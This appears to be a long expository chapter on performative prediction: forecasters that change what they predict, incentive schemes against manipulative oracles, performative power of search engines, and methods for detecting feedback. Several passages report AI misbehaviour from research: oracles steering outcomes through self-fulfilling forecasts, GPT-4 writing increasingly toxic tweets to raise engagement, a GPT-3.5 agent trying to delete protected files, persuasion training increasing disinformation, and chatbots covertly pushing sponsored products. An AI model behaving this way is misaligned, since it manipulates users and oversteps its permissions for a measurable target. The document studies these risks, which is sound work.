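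Hudson proposes having two forecasters compete, rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. An outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision towards it. Suppose both say that the better action has only a 20 per cent chance of success, when the true chance is 50 per cent. If one switches to the true figure, a decision-maker who believes the more favourable forecast will choose that action. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest one scores better by 0.09. The main theorem assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. In a toy environment, this kind of training also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

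### Forecasts scored only when nobody sees them

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding a small random share of an oracle's answers and rewarding it only for those. An automatic system scores each hidden answer after the outcome occurs. Since nobody has read that answer, it can't have influenced the outcome, and the oracle gains nothing by manipulating anyone.

They tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, a company earned its original profit. If people saw the forecast, the company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its public forecasts stayed wrong. The network learned to predict 6 for a company whose original profit was 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. A public forecast of 10.5 would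 have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

It can be acceptable for a warning to turn out wrong because people acted on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want such self-negating predictions. Hidden scoring doesn't penalise an oracle for these, because it rewards describing what would have happened if nobody had seen the answer.

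The method is slow, since an oracle that hides one answer in 100 learns from only 1 per cent of its forecasts. It also fails if people who can't see an answer get it another way. Rubi and Johannes expect users to rephrase an important question and ask it again. The hidden answer would then no longer describe a world without a forecast. Two companies' oracles could cause the same problem. If each predicts the price of computer chips assuming that its own answer is hidden but the other's is public, their answers can still converge on a self-fulfilling forecast.

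### Paying for results instead of accuracy

A decision-maker could instead pay the forecaster based on how well things turn out. In the example with two actions, paying 1 for success and 0 for failure gives an honest forecaster 0.5 on average and a dishonest one 0.25. But the forecaster would also average 0.5 by claiming success rates of 90 and 10 per cent, because the decision-maker would still choose the better action. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small bonus for accuracy makes the forecast for the chosen action honest too. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between any two actions, so the decision-maker has to know roughly how large that difference is.

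Hudson objects that people often can't specify what they value well enough to reward it. Experiments with language models show that pursuing a target that is easier to measure can cause harm. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues described "in-context reward hacking", in which a model, without any retraining, pursues a target through repeated feedback and causes harmful side effects. According to *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Pan's team found that GPT-4 wrote increasingly toxic tweets when it tried to raise engagement, and that a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to complete a task.

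Wan and colleagues repeated the tweet task with four models. Toxicity trended upward in 55 per cent of runs for GPT-3.5, 76 per cent for GPT-4, 69 per cent for Qwen2.5-72B and 85 per cent for Llama-3.1-405B. Random drift would produce an upward trend in about half the runs, so the GPT-3.5 figure is only slightly above chance. The engagement scores came from GPT-3.5, not from real readers, and all four models are now old. GPT-4's figure fell to 37 per cent when the model first listed safety rules and then searched for tweets that followed them.

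Training on feedback can make such side effects a lasting part of the model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. After one kind of training, Qwen3-8B's social media posts beat those of the untrained version 57.5 per cent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The exception was disinformation in Llama-3.1-8B's posts, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent. The simulated customers were a reasonable guide to real ones in the one case El and Zou checked, as people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

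### Limiting what a forecaster can publish

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets an oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people have checked in advance. This could prevent a long, manipulative message, but a short answer can still be self-fulfilling. If the list for the bank contained only "5 per cent" and "95 per cent", the oracle could cause a run.

Limits on who may publish forecasts could make steering worse or better, depending on how they distribute influence. Licensing a single official forecaster would concentrate influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome of an event, produces nearly honest forecasts if every trader has little weight. Under the Brier formula, if a published forecast is the average of 100 people's forecasts and the total slope is 0.5, each person has a slope of only 0.005 and has no incentive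 to misreport by more than a quarter of a percentage point.

A market of small traders can still settle on a 95 per cent chance of a bank run, because no single trader can move it to 5 per cent. The protection also depends on the traders forecasting separately. If all 100 use the same AI model and its developer rewards it for their combined accuracy, the full slope of 0.5 applies to the model again.

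## Measuring how far a system changes what it predicts

How much a forecaster can gain by steering the outcome depends on how strongly its forecasts affect it. This effect is hard to measure because records show only what happened after the forecasts people received. Suppose defaults rise from 5 to 7 per cent after a bank deploys a new lending model. The model may have caused the rise by leading the bank to charge risky borrowers more interest. But if a recession alone would have raised defaults to 8 per cent, the model prevented some of them. The default rate alone doesn't show which happened, because nobody knows how the same borrowers would have done under the old model.

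Researchers can't tell how far a system changes what it predicts just by reading its answers. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people had about 10,000 exchanges with an AI across 30 kinds of decision. On average, the choices of people with opposite inclinations moved closer together, even though the AI's advice favoured what each person was already inclined to do, which might have been expected to move them further apart. The effect of an answer also depends on how many people get it, since a route that saves one driver time can clog a road when thousands take it.

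Testing a model before release has a different problem, because the outcomes in the test data were recorded under another model's predictions. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) calculates the resulting error. Suppose an analyst fits a model to outcomes recorded under the old predictions and uses it to forecast outcomes under new ones. If outcomes respond linearly to predictions, the squared error rises by b² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions, where b is the change in the expected outcome per unit change in the prediction. With b = 0.5 and every prediction changed by 20 percentage points, the expected outcomes move by 10 points and the squared error rises by 0.01. The analyst can't calculate this increase in advance without knowing b.

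### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change its users' behaviour. Let z(u) be the data on user u under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) the data on the same user if the firm switched to algorithm f. With n users, the firm's performative power is

P = max_f (1/n) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where dist measures how far apart the two sets of data are, E averages over chance, and max_f picks the algorithm with the largest effect among those the firm could adopt.

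The distance counts changes in either direction. If a new algorithm made one user watch ten more minutes of news a day and another watch ten fewer, the average viewing time would stay the same, but the average size of the change would be ten minutes. The result also depends on what the investigator measures. A video platform may have a lot of power over which videos people watch but little over how long they watch, and its power over the people who make the videos is a separate quantity.

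Performative power is meant for competition regulators, who usually start by defining a market and working out each firm's share of it. That is difficult for a free service that competes with many different products. To measure performative power, regulators need only measure the effect of the firm's algorithm. A competitor would reduce that effect even if the regulator had overlooked it. But power isn't the same as harm, and Hardt and colleagues suggest using the measure to decide which firms to investigate further.

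Performative power, P, also limits how much a firm can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the lowest possible, where L is again the maximum change in the loss per unit change in a case. A firm with very little performative power therefore loses almost nothing by treating the data as fixed.

Their first estimate came from a 2015 study of search advertising by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Search engines score competing ads and give the first slot to the highest score. The study compared ads that narrowly won the first slot with ads that narrowly missed it. Ads in the second slot got about 23 clicks for every 1,000 times they appeared, and moving to the first slot added 4.8 clicks, an increase of 21 per cent.

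A search engine could make this swap for everyone by slightly changing its scores, so its power is at least 0.0048 by this measure. Generalizing from one viewer to all viewers assumes that the ads one person sees don't affect what another person clicks. That assumption is reasonable for search ads but would be wrong for traffic advice.

### The Powermeter experiment

Outside researchers can't change Google's algorithm, but they can change what a volunteer sees on screen. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt did this in *An engine not a camera* (2024) with Powermeter, a Chrome extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, Powermeter hid the page, chose an arrangement at random, applied it to the results and displayed them in about 40 milliseconds. It recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited. A participant who repeated a search got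 the same arrangement.

On Google, the extension either left the page unchanged or made one of six changes. Three swapped two ordinary results: the first and second, the first and third, or the second and third. The fourth hid the shopping boxes, which display products with pictures, and the fifth also hid the ads at the top. The sixth hid the boxes and ads and swapped the first two results. On Bing, which participants used much less, the only change was to swap the first two results.

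The experiment recorded 56,971 clicks from 85 participants between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers removed each person's first four days and the pages that the extension couldn't read reliably, which left 45,625 clicks. Google accounted for 98.9 per cent of them.

| Change on Google | Result that loses clicks | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Swap first and second | First | 44% |
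| Swap first and third | First | 63% |
| Swap second and third | Second | 39% |
| Add a shopping box | First | 23% |
| Add ads and a box | First | 44% |
| Add a box and swap first and second | First | 53% |
| Add ads and a box, and swap first and second | First | 66% |

The top result got 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place, 24 per cent when moved to second and 16 per cent when moved to third. The last four rows cover only searches that normally produce a shopping box, about 3 per cent of the total. The researchers estimated the effect of adding a box or ads by comparing pages that had them with pages where the extension had hidden them. The effect of the swap seemed even larger on Bing, but that estimate comes from only about 600 searches.

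In every order the researchers tried, the first result got the most clicks. A search engine that ranked these results by clicks alone would have kept any of the orders, so all of them were close to performatively stable. Google's order still seemed the best, because its usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were placed first.

These effects give a lower bound on Google's power for two reasons. Power is the largest effect of any change Google could make, and the researchers tried only a few mild ones. They also measured the overall click rate, in which opposite changes by different users cancel out, whereas the formula adds up the sizes of those changes. Swapping the first and third results lowered the top result's click rate by 27 percentage points, so Google's power over clicks on that result is at least 0.27.

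The bound applies to these participants, whom the researchers recruited personally, and to occasional changes. If Google permanently put worse results first, users might learn to scroll down or move to another search engine. The European Commission had to stop its own experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

That experiment was part of a case in which the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show how their results could apply to the case. Suppose a rival comparison site gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, and 70 per cent of those click when it ranks first or second. If demoting the site and adding boxes and ads reduce those clicks by 53 per cent, a fifth less than the largest loss in the table, Google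 could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30 per cent, of the site's traffic.

### When rivals have no power, and when they do

In one of Hardt and colleagues' models, two competing firms are enough to reduce each one's performative power to zero. The firms offer the same service, and people choose whichever is easier to qualify for. Suppose two lenders both require a credit score of 600, the lowest cut-off at which lending doesn't lose money. If one raises its cut-off to 620, applicants go to the other instead of improving their scores. Lowering it to 580 would lose money, which the model rules out. So neither lender can change anybody's behaviour by acting alone. Economists have long known a similar result for prices, where two sellers of identical goods can be enough to stop either from charging more than cost.

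Applicants still respond to the cut-off of 600 that the two lenders share. If both lenders raised it to 620 together, applicants could not switch to a lender with a lower cut-off, and some would work to raise their scores. Hardt and colleagues point out that firms that collude have the combined power of a monopoly.

Rival AI systems could change in similar ways without their companies colluding, for example if they were trained on the same web pages or used the same underlying model. Someone who switched chatbots would then get much the same advice, as drivers do when they switch navigation apps. The result also relies on applicants comparing the two cut-offs, whereas a chatbot's users may not notice that its advice has become worse for them. Testing each company separately could therefore be misleading. If five identical services each have a fifth of the users, changing one affects only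 a fifth of the population, but a fault shared by all five affects everyone.

### AI search summaries and shopping assistants

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used the same kind of browser extension to study AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places on many of its results pages. They followed 1,065 people in the United States for two weeks each. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people, hid the overviews for 374, and sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Google produced an overview for about 42 per cent of searches. The table gives the average number of clicks per search on ordinary links to other sites.

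| Type of search | Google unchanged | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The overviews reduced clicks by 38 per cent on the searches where they appeared and raised the share of searches that led to no outside site from 54 to 72 per cent. The second row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small difference between the groups there is within the range of chance. Agarwal and Sen give slightly larger effects in a later ProMarket article, with clicks down by 39.8 per cent.

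People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with Google than those who didn't, and they searched about as often. Over 95 per cent of both groups noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, but Google decides where to put them, so those lower down may have answered different kinds of question. Participants in AI Mode clicked even less, at 0.36 times per search compared with 0.52 for people using Google normally. But many of them dropped out or found a way around the extension, and those who stayed may not have been typical.

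*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) compares pages with and without overviews, which is easier than running an experiment. Users clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. The difference might come from the kinds of question that produce overviews, since someone who asks for a film's release date may not need another page. In Agarwal and Sen's unchanged group, the same comparison gives 0.38 with an overview and 0.63 without, a fall of 40 per cent, which is very close to the experimental result. The type of question therefore mattered little in their sample, but they could establish this only by hiding the overviews from some people.

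Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Wikipedia's traffic records. According to Agarwal and Sen, the study compared traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in other languages, which AI overviews presumably didn't affect. Anything else that changed English traffic at that time would distort the comparison. Since not every search displayed an overview, the estimate is smaller than the effect on the searches that did.

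Averaged over all searches, the overviews removed about 0.1 clicks per search (0.42 × 0.23). By the same reasoning as for Powermeter, this is a lower bound on Google's power over visits to other sites. But two weeks is too short for the feedback loop to finish. If publishers write less because they get fewer visitors, later overviews will have less to summarise, and no experiment on individual users would detect that.

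A chatbot can influence a choice through both its wording and the order of its suggestions. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) separates these effects in two randomised experiments, in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. In one condition, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In another, it was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, and in a third, to do so without people noticing. The difference between conditions in how often people chose a sponsored book gives a lower bound on how much such an assistant can influence a single purchase.

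### Learning the effect from logged predictions

A company that records each prediction with the person's features and the outcome could try to estimate how its predictions affect outcomes without running a separate experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang call this method "predicting from predictions". It fits a second model that predicts the outcome from both the features and the original prediction. In principle, the company can then enter a different prediction into this model and calculate what would have happened.

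This fails if the original prediction is a fixed function of the features. Suppose the true outcome is 0.3x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model always predicts ŷ = 0.6x. Every outcome in the records is then 0.6x, and at least three explanations fit perfectly:

- 0.6x, where the prediction has no effect,
- 0.3x + 0.5ŷ, the truth, and
- ŷ, where the outcome simply copies the prediction.

The three explanations imply that b is 0, 0.5 and 1, respectively. If the company now announced 0.9 to someone with x = 1, the forecast outcome would be 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9, depending on the explanation. More records of the same kind wouldn't help to tell the explanations apart. In simulations based on US census data, the second model settled on the wrong explanation and did worse than a model that left out the predictions.

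Adding a little randomness solves the problem. A lender could take borrowers with identical features and a predicted repayment rate of 60 per cent, then treat a random half as if the prediction were 58 per cent and the other half as if it were 62. If the second group repays 2 percentage points more often, b is 0.5. The lender would need nearly 10,000 borrowers in each group to detect so small a difference reliably, but only about a quarter as many if the two predictions were 8 points apart. This estimate of b holds only for predictions in the range the lender tried. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that lending rules are currently an obstacle to randomizing interest rates. But some systems already add noise to their predictions to protect privacy, and that noise would serve the same purpose.

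If the system gives out a few labels instead of a continuous score, an analyst can also identify the effect by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off, as the Wisconsin study of dropout warnings did. Applying the result to people far from the cut-off requires assuming that a label has the same effect on everyone.

A third method relies on the deployed model being more complex than the features' direct effect on the outcome. If the prediction is 0.4x + 0.2x² and the features' direct effect is linear, any curvature in the outcomes must come from the prediction. With the same true response as before, outcomes are 0.5x + 0.1x², and dividing 0.1 by 0.2 gives b = 0.5. But if the direct effect included an extra 0.05x², the same calculation would give 0.75. The two cases can't be told apart from the records, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the direct effect is linear.

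All three versions assume that predictions don't change who applies or what features they have, so they don't cover applicants who game a lending model. They also assume that one person's prediction doesn't affect another person's outcome. Giving a few drivers a different route would measure what the advice does for them, not what would happen if everybody got it. This is why Google's routing experiment switched the routing for whole cities from day to day.

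Many organisations can't use these methods because they never stored the predictions. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang found that public research datasets rarely include predictions. Hardt's calculation of b from two successive retrainings needs only the models, but it assumes that the response is linear and that nothing else changes.

### Keeping predictions from some people

Hospitals often don't record what doctors did in response to a risk score. A simple way to measure the effect of the scores without those records is to calculate no score for a random group of patients, called a hold-out set. Doctors treat these patients as they would have without the model. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares this to a clinical trial, because the difference in outcomes between patients with and without scores is the effect of using the scores.

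The hold-out set also provides training data that the scores haven't influenced. A model trained on it predicts what would happen without score-guided care, which is what a doctor deciding whether to intervene needs to know. According to *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022), the hospital can't get the same data from patients who received a score but no treatment. Those patients aren't a random sample, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated.

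Patients without a score lose whatever benefit it brings, so the held-out set shouldn't be larger than necessary. In an invented example, every 100 patients held out leads to two extra readmissions, and errors in a model trained on n held-out patients cause 20,000/n readmissions among everybody else. Holding out 1,000 patients then results in 20 + 20 = 40 readmissions, while holding out 500 or 2,000 results in 50.

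A held-out set that is large enough for training may still be too small to measure the effect. If 18 per cent of the 1,000 held-out patients return to hospital, compared with 16 per cent of a much larger group with scores, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2-point reduction runs from about −0.4 to 4.4, so the hospital couldn't be sure that the scores helped.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that withholding scores must not expose patients to unacceptable risk, but that every alternative also has drawbacks, including never updating the model. If nobody records the treatments, a hold-out set may be the only workable way to update a model that affects its own outcomes.

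The hospital has to log who was in the held-out set and what happened to them, but not the predictions or treatments. It learns only the effect of having scores compared with having none, not how outcomes would change if the scores were higher or lower. Doctors who have learned from the scores which kinds of patients are at risk may treat held-out patients differently, which makes the effect look smaller. The method can't work for a public forecast, such as a Zestimate or an election poll, because no one can withhold it from a random group.

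### Testing whether the model caused the drift

Sometimes an engineer only wants to know whether there is any feedback. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call for tests that could detect it without identifying the whole causal effect. Ordinary drift detectors don't do this, since they detect changes in the data but don't show whether the model caused them.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed a test called CheckerBoard that temporarily replaces the model with an arbitrary pattern. A video platform could use it like this:

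1. Divide visitors into two groups by some feature, such as age. Predict that one group will like cooking videos and the other won't.
2. After 1,000 visits, swap the two predictions, and keep swapping them every 1,000 visits.
3. In each period, compare the first 100 visits with the last 100 to see which kinds of visitor became more common.
4. Test whether a kind of visitor increased more in periods when the forced prediction was right for them than when it was wrong.

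If accurate predictions bring in more visitors of the same kind, the number of those visitors should rise and fall as the pattern switches. A holiday or a change in fashion can also alter the mix of visitors, but its effect is unlikely to reverse every 1,000 visits.

In simulations with 100,000 cases each, the test detected feedback more often when it was stronger and when each period was longer, so detecting a slow response requires long periods. When there was no feedback, between 0 and 20 per cent of runs raised a false alarm, depending on the settings. The significance threshold would suggest only 1 per cent, so an engineer shouldn't rely on a single detection. Gower-Winter and colleagues used artificial data, or existing datasets with artificial feedback added, and haven't shown how the test performs on a live system.

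The engineer has to log the features, the forced predictions, the true labels and the order in which cases arrived. The test checks for changes in which cases appear, so it could miss a prediction that changes people's outcomes but not who turns up. It also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Running the test gives some people deliberately arbitrary predictions, which may be acceptable for videos but not for loans or medical care. Sending only part of the traffic to the test exposes fewer people to these predictions but makes feedback harder to detect.

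### Confidence intervals when errors carry over

A model retrained on a limited sample will be slightly wrong. Because the model helps to produce the next batch of data, its error affects that data too. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026; preliminary version 2025) gives a method for calculating confidence intervals that account for the error carried over from earlier rounds.

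The linear response shows how much it matters. If each round's sampling error has variance v, and a fraction b of the previous error carries over, the variance follows

Vₜ₊₁ = b²Vₜ + v,

which settles at v/(1 − b²). When b is 0.8, this is 2.8 times v. A standard 95 per cent interval, which is based on v alone, would contain the stable prediction only about 76 per cent of the time. When b is 0.5, the figure is 91 per cent. Further retraining doesn't help, because every round adds a new error to what is left of the old ones.

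The standard interval correctly describes the uncertainty in the best fit to the latest batch of data, but that batch came from a slightly wrong model. In three settings, Gao and colleagues found that standard intervals were reliable for the latest best fit but could miss the stable model much more often than they should. The settings were artificial data, a simulation based on a study of school pupils, and a system that learns which language model should answer each question.

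To correct the intervals, the engineer needs to know how sensitive the data are to the model. Gao and colleagues estimate this by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and recording how the data change. The engineer therefore has to keep the exact parameters of every deployed version and the data each one produced. An earlier method by Cutler and colleagues applied only in the limit of infinitely many updates. Gao and colleagues' method works after a fixed number of rounds if each round has enough data, so it suits a government that can change a policy only a few times.

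The theory applies only when ρ is below 1 and the response changes smoothly, so it does not cover decisions with a sharp cut-off that everyone shares. It also assumes that only the model changes the data. If a recession began between two versions of a lending model, the method would attribute the extra defaults to the change in the model. The intervals describe where retraining will settle, but they do not show whether a better model exists.
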